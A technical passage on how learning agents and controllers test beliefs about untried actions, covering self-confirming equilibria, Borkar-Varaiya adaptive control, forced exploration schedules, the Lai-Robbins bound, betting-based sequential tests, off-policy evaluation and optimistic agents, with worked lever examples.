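Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, give a numerical example of a simpler case. One arm always gives a reward of 0. The other gives +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, an average of 0.2. The agent starts out believing that this second arm loses 0.2 on average, about as firmly as if it had already seen two gains and three losses. If the agent values a reward in the next round half as much as one now, it never tries the arm. If it values the later reward 0.9 times as much as one now, it tries the arm but gives up once losses outnumber gains by two, including the imagined ones. A loss on the first try, which has probability 0.4, is enough to make it stop. An agent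 that followed this rule indefinitely would abandon the better arm with probability 2/3. A belief that the arm brings lasting punishment would also deter a far more patient agent.

*Adaptive control of Markov chains, I* (Borkar and Varaiya, 1979) studies a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend on the current state, the action and an unknown parameter from a finite list. The engineer fixes a control law for each parameter in advance. In every round, the controller finds the parameter that makes the data so far most probable and applies its control law, without planning any experiments. Borkar and Varaiya proved that the estimates converge to a parameter that gives the right transition probabilities for the actions its own control law chooses, but that parameter may give wrong ones for every other action.

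In the lever example, suppose the list contains the real machine, with the law "pull B", and H, with the law "pull A", and the controller pulls B when the two are tied. It therefore starts with B. If the first pull gives a blank, the data are nine times as probable under H, so the controller switches to A. The real machine and H give A the same probability of paying, so the ratio stays at nine and the controller never goes back to B. The controller makes this permanent switch as soon as blanks on B outnumber payments, which has a total probability of 1/9. It then loses 0.3 a round indefinitely, even though all its predictions about A are right.

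In 1974, Petr Mandl had shown when this cannot happen. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimistic World Models* that the estimates converge to the truth if any two candidate models differ in every state and after every action, because then whatever the controller does will separate the candidates. Even simple bandits violate this condition, as our two machines do because they don't differ on A. Mete and colleagues add that many recent learning agents work like the old controller. They fit a neural network to their experience as a model of the world, then train a policy inside that model.

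The errors that survive lean in one direction. Write J(p, π) for the reward that policy π earns if model p is true. Suppose the controller has settled on a model p and on the policy π that is best for p, while the truth is p*. The two models agree about everything that happens under π, so

J(p, π) = J(p*, π) ≤ the best reward obtainable under p*

If a model overestimated the best possible reward, the controller would act on it and receive less than predicted, which would be evidence against the model. The controller's estimate of the best possible reward is therefore never higher than the true one. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as a built-in bias of maximum likelihood towards models with lower optimal rewards.

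Fudenberg and Levine find the same asymmetry in economic policy. A government soon gets evidence that it was wrong if it adopts a bad policy expecting it to work, but gets none if it rejects a good policy expecting it to fail. In their simulations, agents who overestimated an arm always eventually discovered their mistake, though sometimes after considerable losses. Agents who underestimated one either never tried it or tried it and usually learned its value.

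Game theorists call the state in which such beliefs persist a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it as a state in which each player's strategy is a best response to what that player believes about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. Beliefs about moves that nobody makes may be wrong. A Nash equilibrium is stricter because each strategy must be a best response to what the others would really do, including after moves that never occur. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) state the condition in a form close to the theorem about histories. In their version, players see how each game ends, and their beliefs need only fit the distribution of endings.

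In one of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, a government chooses between high and low redistribution, and a citizen then decides whether to invest. Under low redistribution, an investment costs 1 and returns 2, and luck adds 1 on average, so the citizen invests and gets 2. Under high redistribution, the citizen gets 1 whether or not the investment succeeds, minus any cost of investing, so the citizen doesn't invest. The government's payoff is the citizen's, plus ½ for fairness if redistribution is high. The government believes that the citizen won't invest under either policy, so it expects 1½ from high redistribution and 1 from low. It chooses high redistribution and sees no investment, as it predicted, although low redistribution would have given it 2.

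Some evidence suggests that such errors are large in practice. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Fudenberg and Levine distinguish between losses that players could see from their own play and losses they could discover only by trying something else. In laboratory data they had analysed earlier, the proposers' undiscovered losses were three to five times the losses that the other players knowingly accepted by refusing.

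### Untested, unfalsifiable and harmless claims

A hypothesis may survive a long game because the agent never tested it, because nothing could have counted against it, or because it is true. If the agent always pulls A, H is merely untested. Two payments from B would refute it at level 0.05, and an agent that pulled B could observe them.

The claim that B pays with a probability somewhere between 0 and 1 is different, because no bettor can gain against it, however many times the agent pulls B. The claim is true but not useful. Even if all its beliefs are true, an agent that knows nothing else about B and judges each lever by its worst case will value B at 0 and always pull A. On the real machine, it earns 0.3 less per round than it would by pulling B.

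Other false claims can go unrefuted without reducing the agent's reward. If B instead paid with probability 0.5, H would still be wrong about B, but A would be the better lever and the agent would lose nothing by pulling it. Pulling B would still refute H, at an average of 0.51 nats per pull, but each pull would reduce expected reward by 0.1. The agent cannot tell from pulling A alone whether its mistake about B is harmless, because it would see the same histories whether B paid with probability 0.5 or 0.9.

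Sometimes the structure of a problem guarantees that an agent cannot refute certain claims about actions it hasn't tried. Control engineers have studied this in simple systems where the agent tries to hold a reading x near zero. Each round, the reading changes to ax + bu plus random noise, where u is the agent's action, and the agent incurs a penalty of x² + u². The best policy is to set u = −kx, where the number k is called the gain. The reading then changes to (a − bk)x plus noise, so the agent can learn a − bk but not a and b separately. *Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (2022) describes this problem in a controller that always acts on its latest estimate. As the estimate settles, the gain settles too, and the controller stops learning about any other gain.

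Suppose a and b are both 1, but the controller believes a is 0.8 and b is 0.6. The best gain for those beliefs is 0.5. The controller predicts that x will shrink by a factor of 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5 each round, and it does, because 1 − 1 × 0.5 is also 0.5. The best gain for the true values is about 0.62, so the controller's average cost is about 3% higher than necessary. But while the gain stays at 0.5, no bettor can profit from the controller's errors about a and b.

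If a is really 0, the current reading has no direct effect on the next one. The best policy is then u = 0, under which b has no effect. A controller whose model has the right a, but has b as 5 when it is really 1, can therefore act optimally forever. If a is not 0, a controller that has settled on the truly best gain, and whose model fits its observations, must have both numbers right. For systems with several readings, where matrices replace a and b, *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018) shows that good control is enough to identify the system only if the matrix replacing a has full rank. For a single reading, this means that a is not 0.

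*Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) uses a condition for when ignorance about the model is harmless. It requires that any small change to the model that cannot be detected from data gathered under the best controller also leaves the best controller unchanged. An engineer can check this condition for a given model. But it covers only small errors near the true model, so it doesn't rule out settling on a different controller, such as the one with a gain of 0.5.

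### Generalising from tried actions to untried ones

An agent may seem able to test its beliefs about B by pulling A if the two levers have something in common. Suppose the agent believes that B pays with probability 0.1 and that both levers pay with the same probability. Together these beliefs imply that A pays with probability 0.1. If A actually pays with probability 0.6, each pull of A adds an average of 0.75 nats to the log wealth of a bettor against that prediction, and the typical bettor's wealth reaches 20 after about four pulls.

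The bettor has refuted the two beliefs taken together. An agent that still believes the levers are alike will conclude that B pays with probability 0.6. Another agent may decide that the levers differ and still believe that B pays with probability 0.1. Both are wrong, and further pulls of A cannot correct either of them. Taken alone, the belief about B is a partial hypothesis that allows A any probability, so a bettor against it can't gain from any pull of A. Testing whether the levers are alike requires pulling B, which would also test the belief about B directly.

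The reply is stronger when there are many actions. If an agent has tried fifty of a machine's hundred levers and found that they pay equally often, the hypothesis that all the levers are alike has had many chances to fail, which is a good reason to expect the next lever to pay as often too. But the history would have been the same if the other fifty levers never paid, so no bettor can have refuted that possibility. Anyone who dismisses it relies on something besides the bets, such as a preference for simple hypotheses or knowledge of how the maker builds these machines.

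Such outside knowledge is often good. The economist Frank Hahn suggested that firms may keep a poor price because they wrongly expect profits to fall if they change it. Fudenberg and Levine doubt that this lasts. Firms and their rivals constantly vary their prices in small ways, and if profit changes smoothly with price, a firm will learn from those variations which way to move. It should at least reach a price that is better than nearby prices. A much higher or lower price might be better still, but the small variations don't test that.

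In games, a player who knows what the others want can often work out how they would respond to a move that nobody has made. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine built this reasoning into a narrower version of self-confirming equilibrium. In the redistribution example, a government that knew the citizen's payoffs and trusted the citizen to act on them could deduce that low redistribution would bring investment. It would then try the policy. If no investment followed, it would know it was wrong about the payoffs or about whether the citizen acts on them, but it might not know which.

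A false link between actions can also keep an agent from taking the better one. Fudenberg and Levine imagine two countries competing for a foreign investor and an international agency that decides whether both should offer the investor a monopoly. In one period out of ten, one of the governments refuses to offer a monopoly, and all the investment goes to the other country. The agency's economists find from the records that a country without a monopoly gets nothing, while a country with one has an average welfare of 3.3. They recommend monopolies everywhere. If both countries refused at once, the investor would have nowhere better to go and would invest in both, giving each a welfare of 4.

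The agency has plenty of data on periods in which one country refused, but none on periods in which both did. Its economists have assumed that two refusals would work like one. If each government refused independently in one period out of ten, both would refuse in one period out of a hundred, and only those periods could provide evidence against the assumption.

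## How often an action must be tried

An agent can test its claims about action B by trying B now and then, whatever it believes about B. Learning theorists call this forced exploration. The agent loses reward by doing this whenever its beliefs are right, so it has to decide how much to explore.

Suppose the agent trusts H but pulls B with probability 0.01 in each round. A bettor against H gains an average of 1.76 nats of log-wealth per pull of B, and at that rate would reach ln 20 after about 170 rounds. The actual wait averages 250 rounds, because the bettor reaches ln 20 only once B has given two more payments than blanks, which takes 2.5 pulls on average.

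The agent can then drop H and earn 0.3 more per round by pulling B. If H had been true, though, each experiment would have reduced its reward by 0.5 on average, and average regret would have stayed at 0.005 per round however long the agent played.

### Exploration that fades

The agent can make this loss shrink toward zero by exploring less as time passes. Suppose that in each round t it pulls B as an experiment with probability εₜ, independently of the other rounds. The expected number of experiments in n rounds is then ε₁ + … + εₙ. By the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, the agent is certain to try B infinitely often if this sum grows without limit, and certain to stop experimenting at some point if the sum stays finite. If H is true, the average loss per round is 0.5 × (ε₁ + … + εₙ)/n, which tends to zero whenever εₜ does.

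| Probability of trying B in round t | Expected tries in a million rounds | Infinitely many tries? | Total cost if H is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | yes | 5,000 |
| 1/√t | 2,000 | yes | 1,000 |
| 1/t | 14 | yes | 7 |
| 1/t² | 1.6 | no | 0.8 |

An agent that explores with probability 1/t² in round t pulls B in round 1 and might pull it in any later round, so the real machine and H give different distributions over its histories. But the probability that it never pulls B again after round 1 is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which equals ½. One pull raises the bettor's wealth to at most 9, so in at least half of all runs, H is never refuted. A positive probability of trying B in every round therefore doesn't guarantee refutation, because the agent may not try B often enough.

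If the agent experiments with probability 1/t in round t, it keeps trying B, but less and less often. After m rounds, the probability that it reaches round n without another experiment is m/n. After 1,000 rounds, it therefore has a 50% chance of not trying B again by round 2,000, and the expected wait for the next try is infinite. If B changed late, the agent could take a very long time to notice.

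The agent can explore on a fixed schedule, without random draws. It could pull B in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which gives 1,000 tries in a million rounds and infinitely many in the long run. The share of rounds spent on B still tends to zero, so the average loss per round from exploring does too.

Environments with memory need more exploration, since the untested claim may concern a run of actions. Suppose an agent has to take two unusual actions in a row to expose an error, and explores independently in each round with probability 1/t. It takes the pair in rounds t and t + 1 with probability 1/(t(t + 1)). These probabilities add up to 1, so the agent will take the pair only finitely often. If it explores with probability 1/√t instead, the probability of the pair is roughly 1/t, which has an infinite sum, so the agent will take the pair infinitely often. A run of k unusual actions needs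 exploration probabilities of about t^(−1/k), which for k = 3 means some 15,000 experiments in a million rounds. The agent needs fewer experiments if it explores in blocks, deciding with probability 1/t to carry out the whole run.

### The price of doing well on every machine

An agent can keep exploring forever, with its loss per round from exploring shrinking to zero, and still explore far too little. Suppose lever A still pays with probability 0.6 but lever B now pays with probability 0.5, making A the better lever. An agent that explores with probability 1/t in round t tries B about 14 times in a million rounds. In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower bound on how often an agent must try a worse lever to do well on other machines too.

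Their bound applies to any policy whose regret grows more slowly than every power of n, the number of rounds, on every machine of the same kind. For such a policy, the expected number of pulls of B satisfies, in the limit of large n,

E[N_B] / ln n ≥ 1 / D(0.5 ‖ 0.6)

where D(0.5 ‖ 0.6) is the relative entropy from B's true distribution to that of the best lever. It is 0.0204 nats, so the leading term is about 49 ln n, or 677 tries in a million rounds.

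The agent must try B often enough to refute the claim that B is the best lever. There could be a second machine on which A pays with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.61. A good policy pulls B almost always on the second machine and almost never on the first. The agent doesn't know which machine it is playing, so it has to tell them apart from the data.

We say the agent rejects the second machine if it pulls B in fewer than half of the n rounds. On the first machine, a good policy does this with probability close to 1. On the second, it is a mistake that adds at least 0.01 × n/2 = 0.005n to the regret. If the mistake has probability q, expected regret on the second machine is at least 0.005nq, so q is at most that expected regret divided by 0.005n. Since the expected regret grows more slowly than any power of n, q must shrink almost as fast as 1/n.

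The agent has therefore carried out a test that almost always rejects the second machine when it should, and wrongly rejects it with a probability of only about 1/n. Sorting histories into two classes cannot increase relative entropy, so such a test is possible only if the relative entropy between the two distributions over histories is at least about ln n. The machines agree about A, so all of this relative entropy comes from B and equals E[N_B] × D(0.5 ‖ 0.61). E[N_B] must therefore be at least about ln n / D(0.5 ‖ 0.61), and replacing 0.61 with values ever closer to 0.6 gives the bound of Lai and Robbins.

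Betting gives the same number of pulls. A bettor against the claim that B pays with probability 0.6 gains an expected 0.0204 nats of log-wealth per pull, which adds up to 13.8, the natural log of a million, after 677 pulls. An agent that will play n rounds has to refute the claim at a level of about 1/n, because wrongly giving up on the best lever could lose it an amount of reward proportional to n.

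The 677 tries lose about 68 units of reward, compared with the 600,000 that A would bring in a million rounds. If B gave a reward with probability 0.59, each try would lose only 0.01 units but would also give much less evidence. The leading term would then be about 66,500 tries, which would lose 665 units in total.

An agent that tries B 14 times gathers an average of 0.29 nats of evidence against the claim that B pays with probability 0.6, enough to multiply the wealth of someone betting against the claim by about 1.3. Having so little evidence may do no harm on the machine where B is worse. But if B paid with probability 0.7, there would be a 0.22 probability that it paid eight times or fewer in 14 tries and so looked worse than A.

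The bound holds in the limit as the number of rounds grows, so 677 is not an exact minimum for a million rounds. It also doesn't apply to an agent that always pulls A, which has no regret on this machine but does badly on the real one.

Exploring with probability c/t in round t matches the bound on this machine only if c is at least about 49, which the agent can't work out without knowing how far apart the levers' payoffs are. If c is too small, the agent explores too little when the payoffs are close. If c is large, it wastes pulls on levers that are obviously bad. If it instead explores with probability 1/√t, it eventually explores enough for any gap, but it tries B about 2,000 times in a million rounds. Optimistic agents, which value each lever at the highest payoff that is plausible given its data, avoid this problem by adjusting how much they explore as data come in.

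### Choosing actions for the evidence

An agent seeking reward tries action B as little as it safely can, while a tester trying to refute hypothesis H would choose B every time.

In 1959, Herman Chernoff published a procedure for choosing experiments to test hypotheses. The tester starts with a finite list of hypotheses and a set of possible experiments. In each round, the tester finds the hypothesis that best fits the data so far and the rivals that would lead to a different verdict. The tester then draws the next experiment from the mixture that maximizes the slowest growth of evidence against any of these rivals, and stops when the evidence against every one of them is strong enough. Chernoff proved that, as the cost of an observation becomes small compared with the cost of a wrong verdict, no other procedure has a lower expected total cost, to leading order.

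For example, suppose the best-fitting hypothesis is that lever A pays with probability 0.6 and lever B with probability 0.5. One rival differs only in giving A a probability of 0.3, and another only in giving B a probability of 0.6. A pull of A gives 0.192 nats of evidence against the first rival, and a pull of B gives 0.0204 nats against the second. The best mixture pulls A in about one round in ten and B in the rest. The evidence against each rival then grows by 0.0184 nats per round and reaches ln 20 in about 162 rounds. If the levers were pulled equally often, the evidence against the second rival would take about 293 rounds to reach ln 20.

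Chernoff assumed that every experiment can distinguish every pair of hypotheses, which is false here because pulling A gives no information about B. Without this assumption, a tester whose best guess is wrong may choose experiments that never reveal the error, as happened to Borkar and Varaiya's controller. Later versions of the design solve the problem by requiring the tester to try every experiment occasionally.

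Sandoval and colleagues do not use the finite list. Their sampler, SPRUCE, looks for evidence against the hypothesis that a given claim holds for every arm. It first pulls each arm once. After that, it scores each arm by how fast log-wealth would have grown on it under the best fixed bet in hindsight, plus a margin that shrinks as the arm's pulls accumulate and grows slowly with the logarithm of the round number. It pulls the arm with the highest score, so an arm that started badly by chance gets further tries.

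The number of times SPRUCE pulls less informative arms grows only logarithmically. In the long run, wealth therefore grows as fast as if the bettor had known the most informative arm and the best bet on it from the start. Even a bettor who could see every arm's past results, including those of arms not pulled, couldn't do better in the long run. As α tends to zero, the expected time to reach a wealth of 1/α approaches ln(1/α) divided by this best growth rate, which matches a lower bound that Sandoval and colleagues prove for the same class of bets. In a simulated trial of several versions of a treatment, with α = 0.001, SPRUCE needed on average about 44% of the time taken by a tester who used the versions in turn or at random.

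The arm with the highest average reward may not provide the strongest evidence, even when the tester hopes to find a good arm. In *Demonstration Experiments*, Imbens, Masoero and colleagues (2026) consider an experimenter who wants to show that at least one of many treatments beats a known threshold. One of their test statistics subtracts the threshold from each result, divides by an estimate of that arm's standard deviation, and sums the quotients. If no arm beats the threshold, the sum is at most zero on average under any sampling rule. If some arm does, the sum grows fastest when the experimenter samples the arm with the highest signal-to-noise ratio, which is its average excess over the threshold divided by its standard deviation. Their sampler aims for that arm, and they prove that its total shortfall relative to always sampling it grows only logarithmically.

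In a simulation of ten arms over 250 rounds, the arms with higher means were so much noisier that the arm with the lowest mean had the best signal-to-noise ratio. At a small effect size, the proposed sampler detected an effect in about 75% of runs, compared with 26% for equal sampling and 44% for a standard bandit algorithm that favored the arm with the highest mean. When only one arm had an effect and all were equally noisy, favoring the highest mean worked better than the proposed sampler for the same statistic.

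The same conflict appears in their simulation of cash-transfer programmes, based on published evaluations. A transfer of $50 a month to rural households exceeded the cost-effectiveness threshold by the most, $10 on average, but with a standard deviation of $45. A transfer of $20 to poorer households exceeded it by only $4, with a standard deviation of $8. The second programme has more than twice the signal-to-noise ratio, so it is better for showing that some programme works, though not necessarily the better one to adopt.

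These tests rely on approximations for large samples, but the betting guarantee holds exactly at any sample size. With 20 arms and 500 rounds, one test by Imbens and colleagues had a nominal error rate of 5% but rejected a true hypothesis in 9.3% of simulations. The statistic that adds up all the results also requires the experimenter to fix the number of rounds in advance.

Finding every false claim takes more work than finding out whether any claim is false. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection*, keep a separate account for each arm. For each arm whose claim they haven't yet rejected, their sampler draws a random number centred on that arm's average log payoff so far, with a spread that reflects the remaining uncertainty. It then samples the arm with the highest draw. With K arms, the tester rejects k claims together if the account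 for each one holds at least K/(αk). The expected share of rejections that are false is then at most α whenever the tester stops, and the tester never has to withdraw a rejection.

Lin and colleagues also prove a lower bound for a simple case, in which each arm follows either the claimed distribution or one known alternative. When α and δ (the allowed probability of missing a false claim) are small, the number of pulls needed for each false claim is about ln(1/α) divided by the relative entropy from the alternative to the claim. For each true claim, it is about ln(1/δ) divided by the relative entropy in the other direction. Suppose H's claim about B is false and its claim about A is true, and the alternatives are 0.9 for B and 0.5 for A. With α and δ both at 0.05, the leading terms are about two pulls for B and 149 for A, so most of the pulls go to checking the true claim.

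### Testing one policy with another's data

All these bets concern the action the agent has just taken. But an agent may want to estimate how much another policy would earn, without switching to it. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation.

Suppose the current policy pulls B with probability 0.01 and A otherwise, and the agent wants to evaluate a second policy that chooses between them with a fair coin. Under H, the second policy would earn an average of 0.35 per round (half of 0.6 plus half of 0.1), but it actually earns 0.75. Nearly all of the agent's rewards come from A, so before averaging them it multiplies each by a weight, the probability of the action under the second policy divided by its probability under the current one. The weight is 0.5/0.01 = 50 for rewards from B and about 0.505 for rewards from A.

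Write π for the current policy, π′ for the second, and m(a) for the average reward of action a. The expected weighted reward is

Σₐ π(a) · [π′(a)/π(a)] · m(a) = Σₐ π′(a) · m(a)

which is the average reward of the second policy. A bettor can therefore test the claim that this average is at most v. If R is the reward and w its weight, the bettor uses the payoff 1 + λ(wR − v), choosing a stake λ between 0 and 1/v before the round. The payoff is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the claim is true, so Ville's inequality applies.

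The smallest v that the bettor has not refuted is a lower bound on the second policy's average reward. At level α, the probability that this bound is ever too high is at most α. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extends such bounds to current policies that keep changing as they learn. The paper suggests that a company could watch the bound while its old policy runs and switch as soon as it is confident that the new one is better.

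For these weights to exist, the current policy must give a positive probability to every action that the second policy might take. If the agent never pulled B, the weighted average would converge to A's contribution of 0.3, whatever rewards B gave. The condition also rules out algorithms that choose each action deterministically from the past, because they give every action a probability of 0 or 1. Waudby-Smith and colleagues exclude standard upper-confidence algorithms for this reason, and SPRUCE also picks its arms deterministically. An agent that pulls B every hundredth round can refute H as easily as one that pulls it at random with probability 0.01, but only the second can use these weights.

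Trying an action with small probability satisfies the condition but slows the test. The table shows the fastest average growth of log-wealth that a constant stake can achieve against the claim that the coin-tossing policy earns at most 0.35.

| Current probability of B | Weight on a payment from B | Growth per round (nats) | Rounds to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.333 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.100 | 30 |
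| 0.01 | 50 | 0.0115 | 261 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 0.0012 | 2,550 |

When the agent rarely tries B, nearly all the evidence comes from a few payments with large weights, and the bettor has to keep the stake small to avoid going broke in the rounds between them.

A test can still be useful when a few weights are very large. Waudby-Smith and colleagues describe a trial that gives most patients a new treatment with probability 1/5, but gives it to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000, so most of the weights for treated patients are 5 and a few are 1,000. Bounds that depend on the largest possible weight would be very wide, so they use bounds that depend on how much the weighted rewards actually vary. The bettor doesn't need to know the largest weight in advance.

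Waudby-Smith and colleagues also reduce the variation by predicting rewards. The bettor subtracts a prediction from each reward before weighting it, then adds back the average prediction under the second policy. This leaves the expected value unchanged however bad the prediction is, and a good prediction removes much of the noise. They cap the predictions to keep payoffs from becoming negative. A higher cap gives tighter bounds late in the experiment but looser ones early on.

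Their method assumes that rewards don't depend on the agent's earlier actions. If they do, as at the bird feeder, the weighted reward still measures what the second policy would earn in the next round, given the history that the current policy has produced, but not what it would have earned if used from the beginning. To estimate that, the agent has to multiply the weights of all the rounds. For example, an agent that pulls B with probability 0.01 will pull it ten times in a row on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. If its data are used to test a plan to do so, that sequence is the only one that counts, and it gets a weight of 10²⁰. If the agent tossed a fair coin for each pull, the sequence would occur on average once in 1,024 attempts.

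## Testing a hypothesis by following its advice

An agent that explores on a schedule loses reward with every try, even when it tries actions that would be poor choices under every hypothesis it is considering. It can avoid most of this loss by finding the hypothesis that predicts the most reward and doing whatever would be best if that hypothesis were true.

A hypothesis's promise is the best average reward obtainable if it is true. The promise of H is 0.6, from pulling A. Under a rival hypothesis R, A pays with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.9, so R's promise is 0.9 and an agent that considers both hypotheses will pull B. If R is true, the agent earns 0.9 a round and refutes H along the way. If H is true, B mostly gives blanks, and each blank multiplies by 9 the wealth of someone who bets against R with H as the rival. That wealth reaches 81 after 2.5 pulls on average, and by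 then the agent has lost 1.25 units of reward. The agent that kept trying B with probability 0.01 lost 5,000 in a million rounds.

### Which errors survive

Suppose the true environment μ is on the agent's list, ν has the highest promise on the list, and the agent follows the policy π that is best for ν. If the agent's average reward stays below the promise, ν is wrong about the histories that π produces, and a bettor can refute it. If ν is right about those histories, then, with J(ν, π) again standing for the reward that π earns if ν is true,

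J(μ, π) = J(ν, π) ≥ the best reward obtainable under μ

The inequality holds because the optimal value in ν is at least as high as in μ. No policy can earn more than the optimal value in μ, so π is optimal there. Borkar and Varaiya's controller satisfied the same equality with the inequality reversed, so its policy could be suboptimal.

Following a hypothesis that predicts too much reward therefore tests it, while a hypothesis that predicts too little may never be refuted. For example, a hypothesis may underestimate A by predicting that A pays with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.9. An agent that follows it will pull only B and never refute it, but will lose no reward as a result.

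This protection depends on which hypotheses the agent considers. Suppose it considers H and a hypothesis under which A pays with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5. Following either one means pulling A, so the agent loses 0.3 a round indefinitely. H does no harm only while the agent also considers a hypothesis that predicts a higher payoff, one the machine can actually deliver.

A false hypothesis can also give excellent advice. Suppose the list contains only H and the claim that B pays with probability 0.95. The agent pulls B, which is the better lever, but each pull adds 0.021 nats of evidence against the claim. After about 145 pulls, a bettor will typically have refuted the claim at level 0.05. The agent is then left with H and switches to the worse lever.

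*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) applies the idea to any finite list of environments that contains the true one. The agent drops hypotheses that give the history too low a probability, according to a fixed threshold. It looks for the hypothesis that promises the most again in every round, because in a random environment another hypothesis can overtake the leading one without refuting it.

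An agent that permanently rejects any hypothesis once the wealth against it reaches a fixed threshold risks rejecting a true one. If R is true, the probability that wealth against it ever reaches 81 is 1/81. An agent that then dropped R for good would lose 0.3 a round, so its expected regret would grow by about 0.004 a round. The methods below avoid this by letting the agent try rejected hypotheses again.

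### Upper bounds on the levers

The best-known optimistic rule, the upper-confidence-bound rule, keeps no list. Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, credits it to a 1995 paper by Agrawal. The agent pulls each lever once. In each later round t, it computes for every lever

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / N)

where N is the number of times it has pulled that lever, and it pulls the lever with the highest sum. The square root is a margin for bad luck. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the probability that a lever's true average exceeds the sum is at most 1/t⁴ for any given N. The sum thus serves as the highest plausible payoff by which an optimistic agent values a lever.

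Suppose that on the real machine A pays in round 1 and B gives a blank in round 2. The next three rounds might go like this:

| Round | Sum for A | Sum for B | Lever pulled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 + 1.48 = 2.48 | 0 + 1.48 = 1.48 | A | blank |
| 4 | 0.50 + 1.18 = 1.68 | 0 + 1.67 = 1.67 | A | paid |
| 5 | 0.67 + 1.04 = 1.70 | 0 + 1.79 = 1.79 | B | |

Borkar and Varaiya's controller abandoned B for good after the same blank. This agent returns to B by round 5, because A's margin shrinks as the agent pulls A while B's margin grows with the round number. A sum above 1, such as 1.79, only means that the agent has too little data to rule anything out, since no lever can pay with a probability above 1.

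In the long run the agent pulls A until its margin has shrunk to about 0.3, the difference between the levers. That takes about 300 pulls in a million rounds and loses about 90 units of reward. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that simple rules of this kind keep regret logarithmic at every round, not only in the limit, for any bounded rewards. For this rule, Cesa-Bianchi gives a regret of at most (8K/Δ) ln n + 5K after n rounds, where K is the number of levers and Δ the gap between the best lever and the next best. On the real machine this limit is about 750, which is loose but safe. The bound of Lai and Robbins suggests that about 44 pulls of A would be enough, so the rule explores roughly seven times as much as it needs to.

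Three hundred pulls are not enough to rule out small errors about A. They provide only about 0.25 nats of evidence against the claim that A pays with probability 0.58. The agent does not need a better estimate, because it already knows that B pays more.

The margin in this rule suits rewards within a fixed range, and other kinds of data need other margins. *Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making* (Emmenegger, Mutný and Krause, 2023) derives margins from likelihood ratios. In terms of betting, the agent keeps every hypothesis against which a bettor's wealth is still below 1/α. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least 1 − α, the true hypothesis is never removed from the set, however the agent chooses its actions. The set is smaller when the bettor's estimates are closer to the truth.

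Suppose the bettor uses the universal portfolio and α is 0.05. After ten pulls of A with six payments, the remaining probabilities range from 0.18 to 0.93, so an optimistic agent values A at 0.93. After a hundred pulls with sixty payments, the highest remaining probability is 0.75. If B has proved to be worth more than that, the agent has no reason to pull A.

### A current hypothesis and a challenger

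In an environment with memory, an agent may have to follow a hypothesis's advice for many rounds before the reward it predicts appears. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2006) gives an algorithm for such cases, and *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) develops it further. The set of hypotheses may be infinite as long as it is countable, and observations may depend on the whole history.

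In a deterministic environment, the agent adopts the first hypothesis on its list as its current hypothesis and acts on it until its average reward is close to that hypothesis's promise. It then acts on a challenger, the first hypothesis on the list with a higher promise. If it can't get close to the challenger's promise, the challenger is false and the next one takes its place. If it can, it returns to the current hypothesis, gets closer to that promise than before, and then tries to get equally close to the challenger's.

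This alternation cannot continue forever with the same two hypotheses, because the history must eventually contradict one of them. Either the agent keeps earning the reward the challenger predicts, which is more than the current hypothesis allows, or it falls short and has evidence against the challenger.

When observations are random, the agent needs a measure of contradiction. Ryabko and Hutter give each hypothesis ν a positive weight w_ν, with the weights adding up to 1, and define a mixture ξ that gives each history h the probability

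ξ(h) = Σ_ν w_ν · ν(h)

where ν(h) is the probability of the history if ν is true and the agent follows its actual policy. A hypothesis is in good standing while ν(h)/ξ(h) is at least 2⁻ˢ. The counter s starts at 1, so the first threshold is one half. The algorithm then repeats four steps.

1. The agent follows the best policy for the current hypothesis up to some round k. It chooses k to be more than twice the number of the round in which this step began, and large enough for earlier losses to have little effect on its average reward.
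2. It follows the best policy for the challenger for at least h rounds, where h grows from one trial to the next. After that it continues until its rewards fall too far behind the challenger's predictions, the challenger loses its good standing, or round 3k arrives.
3. If both hypotheses are still in good standing, the agent goes back to step 1 with the same pair. If only the challenger has lost its standing, the agent looks further along the list for a hypothesis with a higher promise than the current one.
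4. Whenever the current hypothesis loses its standing, the agent halves the threshold and adopts the next hypothesis on the list that meets it. Every hypothesis appears on the list infinitely often, so each can return.

If a trial lasts until round 3k, the agent has earned the higher reward predicted by the challenger for two thirds of all rounds so far. Its average reward over the whole history is then clearly above what the current hypothesis predicts, which would happen only finitely often if the current hypothesis were true. If the challenger were true, only finitely many trials would end in a shortfall, because a chance shortfall of that size becomes very unlikely as trials get longer. If there are infinitely many trials, infinitely many must end in one of these two ways, so the history has probability zero under at least one of the two hypotheses, and that hypothesis's ratio to the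 mixture tends to zero.

That ratio is the inverse of a bettor's wealth. The bettor bets against ν and divides one unit of money among the hypotheses by weight, as the universal portfolio divides it among estimates. The policy factors cancel as before, so the portion for a hypothesis ρ becomes w_ρ · ρ(h)/ν(h), and the total is ξ(h)/ν(h). When ν(h)/ξ(h) falls below 2⁻ˢ, the bettor's wealth has passed 2ˢ, which refutes ν at level 2⁻ˢ.

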